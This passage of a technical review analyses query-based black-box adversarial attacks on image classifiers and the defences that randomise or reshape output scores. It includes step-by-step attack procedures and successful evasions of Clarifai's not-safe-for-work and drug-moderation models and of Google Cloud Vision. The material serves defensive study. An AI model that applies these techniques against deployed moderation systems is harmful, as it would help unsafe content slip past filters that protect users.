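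On 100 CIFAR-10 images with stochastic activation pruning, NATTACK took 29 seconds per successful attack, compared with 33 for BPDA. On ImageNet with random resizing, it took 71 seconds, compared with 3.5 for BPDA. Li and colleagues cut the 71 seconds to 48 by training a separate network to predict a good starting centre from the original image. With only 40 samples per iteration, the predicted start also raised NATTACK's success rate from 82 to 91.9 per cent.

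### Does smoothness explain NATTACK's lead?

Li and colleagues write that NES does worse than NATTACK "probably" because some networks are not smooth. Their table only weakly supports this. NES succeeds on over 96 per cent of images with thermometer encoding and with activation pruning, even though thermometer encoding makes the loss jump and pruning makes it random. It succeeds on only 40.3 per cent with the adversarially trained network, where attacks that use exact gradients work about as well as NATTACK. With activation pruning, NATTACK uses fewer queries than NES only if the attacker wants a success rate above 80 per cent.

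An experiment in which they turned NES into NATTACK one change at a time is more informative:

| Version | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Stochastic activation pruning |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| Clip each test image before querying it | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| Also use the tanh change of variable | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Also rescale the losses | 90.9% | 100% |
| NATTACK | 91.2% | 100% |

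In the first column, the change of variable accounts for 28.6 of the 48.9 percentage points between NES and NATTACK. This change has no obvious connection with roughness. It may also have altered how far the test images move, since a step in the new variable is at most half as long in the pixel. Clipping before the query adds 12.4 points. Li and colleagues associate clipping with a smoothed objective, but NES already follows the gradient of an averaged loss. The main effect of clipping may be to stop the attacker from collecting information from images outside the permitted region.

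Li and colleagues were also promoting their own attack, NATTACK. They say they tuned the main settings of the competing methods, including how far NES moves its test images. But when NATTACK failed on an image at first, they adjusted its update size and sample size and tried again, and they don't mention doing the same for the other methods.

ZOO's failures fit the theory better, but comparing ZOO with NES doesn't isolate the effect of the difference step. The two attacks also differ in how many pixels they change, whether they follow the sign of the slope, and whether they minimise L2 distance. Running ZOO on the thermometer-encoded network with difference steps of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03 would test the explanation directly.

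### SPSA against image-cleaning defences

Uesato and colleagues had shown a year earlier that large random-direction steps can get through defences that block backpropagation. They first reproduced each defence's original test, usually with images made to fool an undefended network, and then attacked the defended network directly. The figures are accuracies, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

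| Defence | Dataset and L∞ limit | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy under direct attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | exact gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | averaged exact gradients |
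| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

Only the first two collapses are evidence about score-based attacks. The guided denoiser is an ordinary neural network placed in front of the classifier, so the attacker can backpropagate through both. The original test measured its 75 per cent accuracy against an attack that ignored the denoiser. For random resizing, Uesato and colleagues followed the gradient averaged over the defence's random choices.

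JPEG compression rounds the image in several places, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient. SPSA used a difference step of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels in an 8-bit image, and moved every pixel at once. Rounding to 8 bits would mostly erase ZOO's much smaller step.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to search for a more probable image near the submitted one, and classifies that image instead. Backpropagation through this long search gives vanishing gradients. SPSA avoids this problem because the attacker only compares the final scores. But each query is slow, so Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, and they warn that a longer attack might fool the classifier on more of them.

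These attacks were not designed to save queries. They ran for up to 100 steps, and each step used 8,192 random directions with two queries per direction. An attack could therefore use up to about 1.6 million queries per image, although many finished in fewer than ten steps.

An appendix compares SPSA, NES and ZOO-Adam on undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, all three reduced accuracy to zero within 32,768 evaluations of the network. On ImageNet, they ran each attack on 100 images for at most 300 steps, with different numbers of loss differences per step. The classifier's normal accuracy was 75 per cent, and the attacks left the following accuracies:

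| Differences per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO-Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

ZOO ran here without a smaller attack space or importance sampling. A typical ImageNet network has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, so 256 differences per step over 300 steps can measure only about half of them once. With 8,192 differences per step, ZOO can measure each input about 16 times, and it fools the classifier on most images. ZOO can therefore do badly on large images under an L∞ limit even when the loss is smooth. This problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-10, so ZOO's failures there against thermometer encoding and activation pruning are better evidence that rough losses hinder it.

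### k-winners-take-all

To make the loss rough, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the ReLUs in a network with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the paper's most robust setting, $k$ is a tenth of the layer's size.

An invented example shows where the jumps come from. A layer has the outputs 5, 4.01, 4.00 and 1, and $k=2$, so the next layer receives 5, 4.01, 0 and 0. A neuron there that adds the first two numbers and subtracts the third has the value 9.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 4.02, the layer keeps that output instead of the second. The next layer then receives 5, 0, 4.02 and 0, and the neuron's value drops to 0.98. A ReLU can't cause such a jump, because its output is already zero when it switches off.

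Xiao and colleagues prove that these switches become denser as layers get wider, so that in a wide enough layer even a small change to the image will probably cross one. They explain that training still works because the jumps, though dense when the image changes, are rare when the weights change, and because each weight update averages over many images. They expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth approximation to k-WTA and thought the error from any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

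On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.031, they reported a worst-case accuracy of 13.1 per cent for a normally trained k-WTA network, against 0 for the same network with ReLUs. Adversarial training raised these accuracies to 50.7 and 43.6 per cent. Their only black-box test used adversarial images made on another network and left the two k-WTA networks with accuracies of 62.6 and 73.4 per cent. They concluded that gradient attacks were the stronger threat, but they did not try an attack that queries the scores.

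Tramèr and colleagues retested both networks. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit as they moved the input in a random direction, changing it by no more than 0.1 per cent. The gap stayed roughly constant between jumps to new values. An exact gradient gives the slope between two jumps, but no information about the value after the next jump.

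ZOO's single-pixel measurements would probably have the same weakness. The random direction in the plot changes all 3,072 inputs at once, while ZOO changes one input at a time by 0.0001. Most of these changes would be too small to cross a jump in the loss, so ZOO would measure much the same local slope as backpropagation.

Tramèr and colleagues expected an attack based on finite differences over a larger region to work well. But their final attack, according to the formula they give, averages exact gradients, not differences in the loss. At each of 100 steps, it takes 20,000 gradients at randomly perturbed images, with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel. This reduced the accuracy of the normally trained network to 0 and that of the adversarially trained one to 0.16 per cent. (They quote the original claim for the latter as 50.0 per cent.)

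The formula averages gradients, but they may have used loss differences instead. It divides by the standard deviation of the perturbations, which makes sense for an estimate built from loss differences but not for an average of gradients. The exercise that follows also asks for an alternative to "performing a black-box attack", which suggests that the attack they ran was black-box. If the formula is right, the result shows that a white-box attacker can overcome k-WTA by smoothing, but it doesn't directly show whether an attacker who sees only scores could do the same. If they used loss differences, the attack would have succeeded using only scores, with about two million queries per image.

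Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, read it the first way. They note that Tramèr and colleagues suggested a query attack on k-WTA without testing one. Their study attacks k-WTA and eight other defences with images made on substitute networks. It leaves out attacks that rely on queries alone, partly because a little random noise can stop them, although k-WTA has no random component. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. But a failed substitute attack doesn't prove that a defence is strong, since Li and colleagues found that most images that fooled one defended network did not fool another.

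### Adding smoothing to ZOO

Eustratiadis and colleagues did test ZOO on k-WTA, along with five other defences whose loss surfaces looked jagged when plotted. Four of these add random noise inside the network, and the fifth, Anti-Adversaries, adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous. The smoothed attacks average ZOO's updates or PGD's gradients over 16 images near the current one. The accuracies left on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

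| Defence | ZOO | Smoothed ZOO | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 70.2 | 64.5 | 48.2 | 30.7 |
| Anti-Adversaries | 74.1 | 66.5 | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 70.9 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 37.6 |
| Learn2Perturb | 63.7 | 56.1 | 20.5 | 18.2 |
| Parametric noise injection | 62.1 | 54.3 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| SE-SNN | 59.4 | 44.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 |

Smoothing helps ZOO on every defence, by 8 percentage points on average. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the average gain is 14 points. But smoothed ZOO still does worse than ordinary PGD on all six defences in the table, even though fine roughness should affect PGD's exact gradients at least as much.

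The reason may be that the attack ran for too few iterations. Eustratiadis and colleagues ran smoothed ZOO for only 100 iterations, whereas Chen and colleagues ran up to 1,000 in their CIFAR-10 tests. Even with batches of 128 pixels, 100 iterations would update each of the 3,072 inputs only about four times. The results are therefore poor evidence that these defences resist a score-based attacker who runs more iterations.

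The gain from smoothing is also hard to interpret. Smoothing multiplies the number of queries by 16. For the noisy defences, the attacker also repeats each measurement 16 times, which raises the factor to 256. There is no result for ordinary ZOO with the same number of queries, or with a larger difference step, which would need no extra queries.

A separate PGD test on the noisy defences compares averaging gradients over repeated runs on the same image with averaging them over nearby images. On SE-SNN, accuracy was 46.6 per cent under ordinary PGD, 39.5 with sixteen repeats, 39.7 with sixteen nearby images, and 21.3 with both together. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of averaging complement each other, as one would expect if the loss is both random and jagged. However, the combined attack used 256 gradients per step, compared with 16 for each kind alone. They also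 tried 32 samples of one kind, which lowered accuracy less than the combination did but used only an eighth as many gradients.

The exact-gradient results on k-WTA are consistent with the retest by Tramèr and colleagues. Accuracy is 30.7 per cent with sixteen samples per step and almost zero with 20,000. The networks may differ, but sixteen random images give a very noisy estimate of an average over 3,072 dimensions, so a more thorough attack would probably have lowered the accuracy further.

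### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking the network throughout its training, usually with PGD, and teaching it to classify the altered images correctly. It was the only defence in Uesato and colleagues' study that withstood the stronger attack, and its resistance doesn't seem to come from a rough loss.

If roughness were misleading PGD, a finite-difference attack with a larger step should find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Uesato and colleagues tested this with SPSA. The network was 51 per cent accurate under SPSA and 47 per cent accurate under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. The two attacks also reached similar final losses on almost every image.

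Li and colleagues got much the same result with different attacks. NATTACK succeeded on 47.9 per cent of the images that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, and BPDA on 46.9 per cent. Since the network's accuracy without an attack was 87.3 per cent, NATTACK left it classifying about 45 per cent of all images correctly, close to Uesato and colleagues' figure for PGD. ZOO succeeded on only 16.9 per cent, although NATTACK's result shows that many more images had adversarial examples within the limit. ZOO may have missed them because it favours a small L2 distance, while an attack on a robust network probably has to change many pixels by the full permitted amount.

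Plots by Eustratiadis and colleagues support the same conclusion. They drew the loss surfaces of the nine highest-scoring defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and presented them as examples of strong defences with smooth losses. Each plot covers only a two-dimensional slice, so the loss could still be rough in other directions, but high robustness evidently doesn't require a rough surface like that of k-WTA.

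Adding roughness to adversarial training can weaken the defence. Thermometer encoding raised NATTACK's success rate on adversarially trained networks from 47.9 to 91.2 per cent but lowered ZOO's from 16.9 to 0, so testing only with ZOO would have made a much weaker network look perfectly robust. Similarly, the adversarially trained ReLU network kept an accuracy of 43.6 per cent under the attacks Xiao and colleagues tried, while its k-WTA counterpart fell to 0.16 per cent in the later retest.

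One possible reason is that adversarial training depends on an attack that works. If PGD can't find the harmful images during training, the network never learns to classify them correctly. Replacing PGD with a score-based attack would take much more computation, because training needs new adversarial images at every step and Uesato and colleagues estimate that methods such as SPSA are orders of magnitude less efficient than exact gradients.

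## Experiments with defences that disturb the returned scores

Thermometer encoding and k-WTA change the network, but an operator can instead alter the scores before returning them. A score-based attacker relies on tiny differences between scores, while most users need only the label, so the operator may be able to obscure those differences with little effect on users.

### Noise on the output scores

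Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added fresh Gaussian noise to the scores in every answer, a defence that takes almost no computation. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, tested the defence against more attacks. Both studies used ZOO itself with its difference step of 0.0001. Their networks were about 99 per cent accurate on MNIST, 79 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 72 per cent on ImageNet.

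Khan and colleagues found that noise with a variance of about 0.000001 (a standard deviation of 0.001) was enough to stop ZOO. The networks were as accurate as before even at a variance of 0.0001.

Such small noise works as a defence because ZOO takes logarithms of the scores and then divides by a tiny step. Suppose the strongest rival class has a score of 0.01. Noise of 0.001 changes the logarithm of that score by about 0.1, which becomes a typical slope error of 700 after the division. Averaging $k$ answers to the same image divides the error by $\sqrt k$, so reducing it to 1 would take about 500,000 repeats of each query. With a difference step of 0.01, the error would be 7 and about 50 repeats would be enough.

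Backpropagation gives a white-box attacker the slope of the noisy loss directly, without dividing a difference in loss by a small step. Noise of 0.001 on a score of 0.01 changes that slope by only about 10 per cent. In the experiments, low noise hardly hindered the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Stronger noise hindered it until the attacker averaged a few samples.

Attacks that change all pixels at once also work better against noise than ZOO does. On 100 ImageNet photographs, noise with a variance of 0.0001 reduced the success rate of NES from 100 to 73 per cent, and that of the bandit method from 92 to 58 per cent. At a variance of 0.01, NES succeeded on 2 per cent and the bandit method on 7 per cent. ZOO succeeded on 69 per cent of the photographs without the defence and on none at the strongest noise, a variance of 0.0576.

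Both papers also offer a formula for how much noise an operator can afford. If the top score leads a rival by $\delta$, and each score gets noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the rival comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The papers divide by the variance $2\sigma^2$ instead of the standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. For a lead of 0.5 and a permitted error rate of 1 per cent, their formula allows a variance of about 0.107, at which the real error rate would be 14 per cent. The measured accuracies don't depend on this formula, but an operator who used it to set the noise could lose many correct answers.

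Khan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the noise. They doubled ZOO's iterations and averaged 10, 50 or 100 answers per image, without improving its success rate. By the calculation above, averaging 100 answers would reduce a slope error of 700 only to 70, which may explain the result. Khan and colleagues also argue that some error would remain after any amount of averaging, because the average logarithm of a noisy score differs from the logarithm of the true score. An attacker can avoid that problem by averaging the scores before taking the logarithm.

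Park and colleagues found that averaging did help ZOO-Newton, which succeeded where ZOO-Adam failed. They attribute this to ZOO-Adam's smaller distortions, which is plausible because a slope of 700 can push a pixel to the end of its range under ZOO-Newton but not under ZOO-Adam. But the noise in this test had a standard deviation of 1. If they added it to the scores, no operator would accept the defence, because a ten-class network would classify correctly only about a third of the time even when it was completely certain.

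ZOO's stopping rule may account for part of its failure. In the run that Park and colleagues plotted, the loss jumped so erratically that the attack found no improvement and stopped early. An attacker could turn the rule off. Park and colleagues also tried larger difference steps on MNIST, which helped slightly against the defence but made ZOO much worse on the undefended network. However, they used a noise variance of 0.01, ten thousand times the level that had already stopped ZOO, and a larger step has a better chance against weaker noise.

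Park and colleagues also tried adding noise during training instead of to the returned scores, which produced a clear case of gradient masking. A CIFAR-10 network trained with strong noise on its logits kept 88 per cent accuracy under PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, but accuracy fell to zero when they switched PGD to the Carlini–Wagner loss.

### Noise on the input

Byun and colleagues propose adding small noise to the input as a defence, which takes one extra line of code. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 91.3 to 90.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1 to 75.5 per cent on ImageNet. Doubling the noise reduced accuracy to 87.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 73.9 per cent on ImageNet.

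They expect averaging to take too many queries for most attackers, and they warn that a larger difference step can itself make the gradient estimate worse. Neither problem much hinders an attack that already changes every pixel. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested the random noise defence of Qin and colleagues, which uses the same idea, on a ResNet-18, a medium-sized network with 95.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each attack could change every input by up to 0.05 and make 10,000 queries per image.

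With noise of 0.01, NES still succeeded on 96 per cent of images, compared with 99 per cent without the defence. Success rates fell from 100 to 90 per cent for Square Attack, from 100 to 74 for SignHunter and from 100 to 47 for the bandit method.

Studies disagree about how well ZOO works against randomised inputs. Park and colleagues report that it succeeded on 76 per cent of ImageNet photographs against random resizing and padding, while Li and colleagues had found 6.7 per cent. The L∞ limit in Li and colleagues' test may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues call their figure a reduction, but it is higher than the 69 per cent they report for ZOO without a defence.

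### Random logit scaling

Adding noise to the scores or the input sometimes changes the predicted label. Dashtbani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying all the logits by the same positive number $m$, which they draw again for every query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. They draw $m$ uniformly, either from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000.

In ZOO's loss, the multiplier appears exactly:

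$$\log F_i-\log F_t=m\,(Z_i-Z_t)$$

If the true gap for an image is 10 and $m$ lies between 0.5 and 10, two answers for that image typically differ by almost 40. If the slope at a pixel is 1, the true gap differs by only 0.0002 between ZOO's two test images, and the attacker would need more than a billion repeats to reduce the noise to that size. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test ZOO, but its published version would almost certainly fail.

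They tested five other attacks with the same limits as before. ZO-signSGD, the one not yet described, follows the sign of a gradient estimated along random directions. The success rates on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 | 87.4 | 51.1 | 66.2 | 43.1 | 79.6 |
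| Noise inside the network | 0.6 | 84.9 | 57.5 | 70.9 | 45.1 | 76.7 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4 | 25.7 | 59.9 | 18.8 | 64.2 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0 | 1.6 | 43.1 | 17.9 | 65.4 |

Scaling defends better than either kind of noise against every attack in the table. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, scaling with the wider range reduced the success rate of NES from 99 to 57 per cent, of Square Attack from 100 to 49 and of SignHunter from 100 to 21.

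Many of the remaining successes depend little on the scores. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed only 14 queries on average when it succeeded against the wider range. An L∞ limit of 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 levels in an 8-bit image, and nearly half of the photographs are evidently misclassified after a few random patterns of that strength, which no defence that only alters scores can prevent.

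Small differences in these success rates mean little. For Square Attack against the narrower range, with the same network and query limit, Dashtbani and colleagues report 59.9 per cent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images but 69.3 per cent on all 10,000 test images, a gap too large to be sampling error.

The defence needs one multiplication per class, so it should barely increase the running time, though Dashtbani and colleagues give no measurement. It makes the confidence scores somewhat less reliable. The calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy, rose from 2.7 per cent to 4.0 per cent with the narrower range and 4.5 per cent with the wider one.

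### Averaging and cancelling the random multiplier

Averaging works against scaling because the average logarithmic gap is the true gap times the average of $m$, and a constant factor doesn't mislead an attacker. For the narrower range, the noise in a single answer is 52 per cent of the average gap, and averaging 100 repeats reduces it to about 5 per cent. Widening the range to 1,000 raises the noise in a single answer only to 58 per cent, so most of the wider range's extra effect must come from rounding. When $m$ is large, the top score rounds to 1 and the others to 0, and the attacker learns little more than the label.

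Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with Square Attack on CIFAR-10. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Answers averaged per image | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 97.0 | 92.8 | 83.7 |
| Noise on the logits | 56.5 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3 | 42.5 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 73.2 |

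The first two columns come from 2,000 images and the others from 1,000. The rates for noise fall again at 100 repeats, probably because the attacker runs out of queries after too few steps.

Averaging 25 answers makes the attack almost as successful against input noise as against the undefended network, at about 1,260 queries per success. Scaling resists averaging better, but averaging 100 answers still doubles the attacker's success against scaling with the wider range. Each success then takes about 2,000 queries, roughly 18 times the 115 that Square Attack needed without a defence. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeats could remove the effect of the randomness, but note that heavy repetition makes an attack easier to detect.

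A simple calculation suggests a much more efficient attack, which the experiments did not include. All the scores in one answer share the same $m$, so the attacker can cancel it by taking a ratio of gaps between log scores. In the toy picture, the logits are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. If $m=2$, the log scores for dog and fox are 6 and 8 below cat's. If $m=0.5$, they are 1.5 and 2 below. The ratio of dog's gap to fox's is 0.75 in both cases, and it reaches zero exactly when dog's score equals cat's.

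The randomness does not affect this ratio, so an attacker who minimises it needs no repeated queries. Rounding can still hide the ratio, because with $m=500$ the scores of dog and fox would both be too small to store as 32-bit numbers. But Dashtbani and colleagues assume a service that returns the scaled logits, from which the attacker could compute the ratio for any $m$ in either range. If this attack works in practice, the defence hardly hinders an attacker who sees every score.

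### Scores reshaped to mislead

A deterministic defence returns the same scores each time for the same image, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query. Sizhe Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind ZOO, introduced such a defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), in 2022. It adjusts the returned logits so that the loss the attacker measures rises where the true loss falls. One version reverses the slope everywhere, so an attacker can beat it by increasing the measured loss instead of reducing it. Another version, AAA-sine, makes the measured loss rise and fall in waves, which trap the attacker in misleading local minima.

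Dashtbani and colleagues beat AAA-sine with their Pendulum attack. The attacker tries to lower the loss as usual, switches to trying to raise it after $k$ steps without progress, and switches back after another $k$ failures. This lets the image get past the waves in the loss. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, plain Square Attack succeeded on 45.8 per cent of images. With the pendulum rule and $k=10$, it succeeded on 81.4 per cent, but the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

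*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful way to choose the false slope. For each query, the defence uses the network's weights to calculate the true gradient of the gap between the top two scores. It then searches for a nearby list of scores, with the same top class, that should make the attacker's estimated gradient point as far as possible from the true one. The calculation assumes that the altered logits respond to the pixels in the same way as the real ones, which is only approximately true.

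They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries per image. BruSLeAttack, in the last row, changes only a few pixels. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Logit scaling | AAA-sine | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L∞ | 99.4 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 43.4 | 30.7 |
| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0 | 66.5 | 21.1 | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| Bandit, L∞ | 98.0 | 41.5 | 25.1 | 38.1 | 28.1 |
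| Square, L2 | 87.8 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Bandit, L2 | 82.7 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.8 | 82.9 | 51.8 | 66.8 | 38.6 |

Gradient confusion gives the lowest rate in five of the six rows and does not reduce accuracy. Its lead is less consistent on ImageNet. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, AAA-sine held the L∞ Square Attack to 26.7 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for gradient confusion. Javeri and colleagues did not test ZOO.

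The defence changes the scores more than competing defences do. Javeri and colleagues set a limit of 0.5 on the sum of the absolute changes, but the measured average on ImageNet was 0.58, probably because the method rescales the scores after the search. A change of 0.58 means about 29 percentage points of confidence move from some classes to others. The average for logit scaling was 0.33. Javeri and colleagues put the extra running time at about 15 per cent, which seems low because a backward pass through a network usually takes at least as long as the classification.

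The misdirection doesn't fully explain why the attacks fail. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the direction suggested by the altered scores averaged only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. By Javeri and colleagues' formula, an attacker who takes small random steps would misjudge about 15 per cent of them at those angles. NES attacks often make progress with estimates that are nearly 90 degrees off. Some other effect may matter more, such as sudden jumps in the scores when the search settles on different solutions for neighbouring images. Javeri and colleagues accept that the angles do not establish the cause.

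They also say that the defence provably slows attacks based on gradient estimates. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the size of the true gradient after a given number of steps, and the defence raises this bound. A higher bound weakens the attacker's guarantee of success but doesn't prove that the attack will be slow.

Their adaptive tests were weak. On the vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 24.0 per cent of images when it averaged over ten answers, and on 30.1 per cent when it used the pendulum rule, which Dashtbani and colleagues had designed for AAA-sine. Plain L∞ Square Attack had reached 33.8 per cent on the same network, so neither change seems to have helped the attacker. Averaging only wastes queries when all ten answers are identical. An attack built for this defence might do much better.

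### Attacks that need only the label

Logit scaling and gradient confusion return the true label with every answer, so they do nothing against an attacker who ignores the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this for scaling, and add that label-only attacks need thousands of queries while the best score-based attacks need dozens. Input noise can also hinder label-only attacks, because even small noise can flip the label near a class boundary. Byun and colleagues report that it works against four such attacks.

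An attacker can also use a substitute model trained on the returned labels. Khan and colleagues concede that adding noise to the scores does not stop such transfer attacks. They think stopping these attacks will require designing and training the models differently.

Logit scaling makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without a defence, Square Attack found an adversarial example within the limit for every image it attacked. Logit scaling with the wider range reduced its success rate to 43.1 per cent. Because scaling never changes a label, the defended network would still misclassify every adversarial example found on the undefended one.

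## Tests on commercial image services

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers ran the target network themselves. In 2017, two teams tried estimated gradients on classifiers that companies sold as online services. One attacked Clarifai's models for detecting offensive images, and the other Google Cloud Vision, which labels photographs of any kind.

### Clarifai and grouped pixels

*Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) reports successful attacks on two Clarifai models, with about 200 queries and one minute per image. The 2018 conference version, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, and its *Supplementary material* give more detail.

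Clarifai returned a score for every category, and the scores added up to 1, so the attackers could use nearly the same difference of log scores as ZOO. One model had two categories, "safe for work" and "not safe for work". The other, for content moderation, had categories such as drugs, gore and safe.

They also used symmetric differences, but measured many pixels together. The attacker divides the inputs at random into groups of $k$, raises every input in a group by $h$, then lowers them all by $h$, and compares the two losses. If $v$ is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 elsewhere, every input in the group gets the same estimate, the group's average slope:

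$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+hv)-f(x-hv)}{2hk}$$

The attacker then passes the signs of these estimates to PGD. In laboratory tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, groups of eight inputs gave untargeted success rates of 98 to 99 per cent with about 8,000 queries. On Clarifai the groups contained 10,000 inputs. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 inputs and so needs 20 groups. At two queries per group, five iterations take 200 queries.

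For the main test, Bhagoji and colleagues picked 30 public images that they considered unsafe for work, and Clarifai's model classified 21 of them as unsafe. With an L∞ limit of 16 levels out of 255, the attack made the model classify 16 of the 21 as safe, or 76.2 per cent. They retried the five failures with smaller groups and more iterations, and four succeeded. The published success rate of 95.2 per cent includes these four. The successes took 228 queries on average, though it is unclear whether this includes the failed first attempts.

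In the published example from the content moderation model, the label for a photograph of a white drug and a syringe changed from "drug" with a score of 1.0 to "safe" with a score of 0.67 after 197 queries, though the drug is still clearly visible. Five other images in the supplement needed between 810 and 1,600 queries each. They can't all belong to the main test, because together they used 5,770 queries, while all 20 successes in that test used about 4,560.

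Surprisingly, such coarse estimates were enough. If all slopes have the same size and random signs, a group of 10,000 gives the right direction for only about 50.4 per cent of its inputs. Even the best combination of five such estimates would have about 2 per cent of the effect of an exact FGSM step. Real slopes are less random than this, and the strong pattern of changes may also have fooled the model partly by chance. When Suya and colleagues ran Square Attack on Inception-v3, apparently with the same limit of 16 levels, the first random pattern succeeded on about 35 per cent of images. Bhagoji and colleagues give no success rate for random noise on Clarifai, so we can't tell how much their gradient estimates contributed.

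### Google Cloud Vision and partial scores

Google Cloud Vision gave attackers less information. It returned a varying number of labels per image, up to ten, and Google published no full list of the several thousand possible labels. The scores did not add up to 1 and were not softmax outputs, so the justification for ZOO's loss does not apply to them.

In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) ran an untargeted and a targeted attack, both with NES gradients and an L∞ limit of 0.1. The untargeted attack started from a photograph of a rifle, and the service's labels for it included "weapon" and "firearm". The loss was the highest score of any label similar in meaning to "gun". Lowering only the score of "firearm" might have moved "weapon" to the top, and that label would still have been correct.

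The targeted attack was meant to make the service label a photograph of skiers as "dog". "Dog" wasn't among the labels for the original photograph, so the attackers had no score to increase. They solved this by starting from a photograph of a dog and working backwards:

1. Clip the dog photograph so that every pixel is within a wide distance of the skiers photograph (0.5 in the laboratory version).
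2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and move the image to raise that score.
3. Reduce the permitted distance slightly and clip the image again. If "dog" drops out of the returned labels, try a smaller step or a smaller reduction.
4. Repeat until the distance reaches the final limit.

Because "dog" stays on the list throughout, the attacker always has a score to guide the search. The final image looks like the skiers, but the service gave "dog" 91 per cent. It also returned two labels that fit the scene, "snow" at 84 per cent and "winter" at 67 per cent.

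Ilyas and colleagues presented the targeted attack again in their 2018 paper. They showed one photograph for each kind of attack and did not say how many queries each took or how many other photographs they tried. With their laboratory settings, reducing the distance from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 400 steps of 0.001, and each step needs at least 50 queries for the gradient, so the reduction would take at least 20,000 queries. They may have used other settings on Google's service.

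The laboratory tests in "Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" give a better idea of how much missing scores hinder an attacker. On Inception-v3, with random target classes and a perturbation limit of 0.05, NES reached the target for 99.2 per cent of 1,000 images when all scores were available, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6 per cent and the median rose to 49,624.

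They also tested the case where the classifier returns only the top label. The attacker adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often the classifier still returns the target label. This count replaces the score, but estimating each gradient takes thousands of queries. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

In the two tests, attacks of this kind worked on the models that Clarifai and Google had online at the time. Neither team reports repeating an attack on the same image with new random choices, or checking whether the attack still worked after the company updated its model. The 21 Clarifai images are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the Google examples give no rate.

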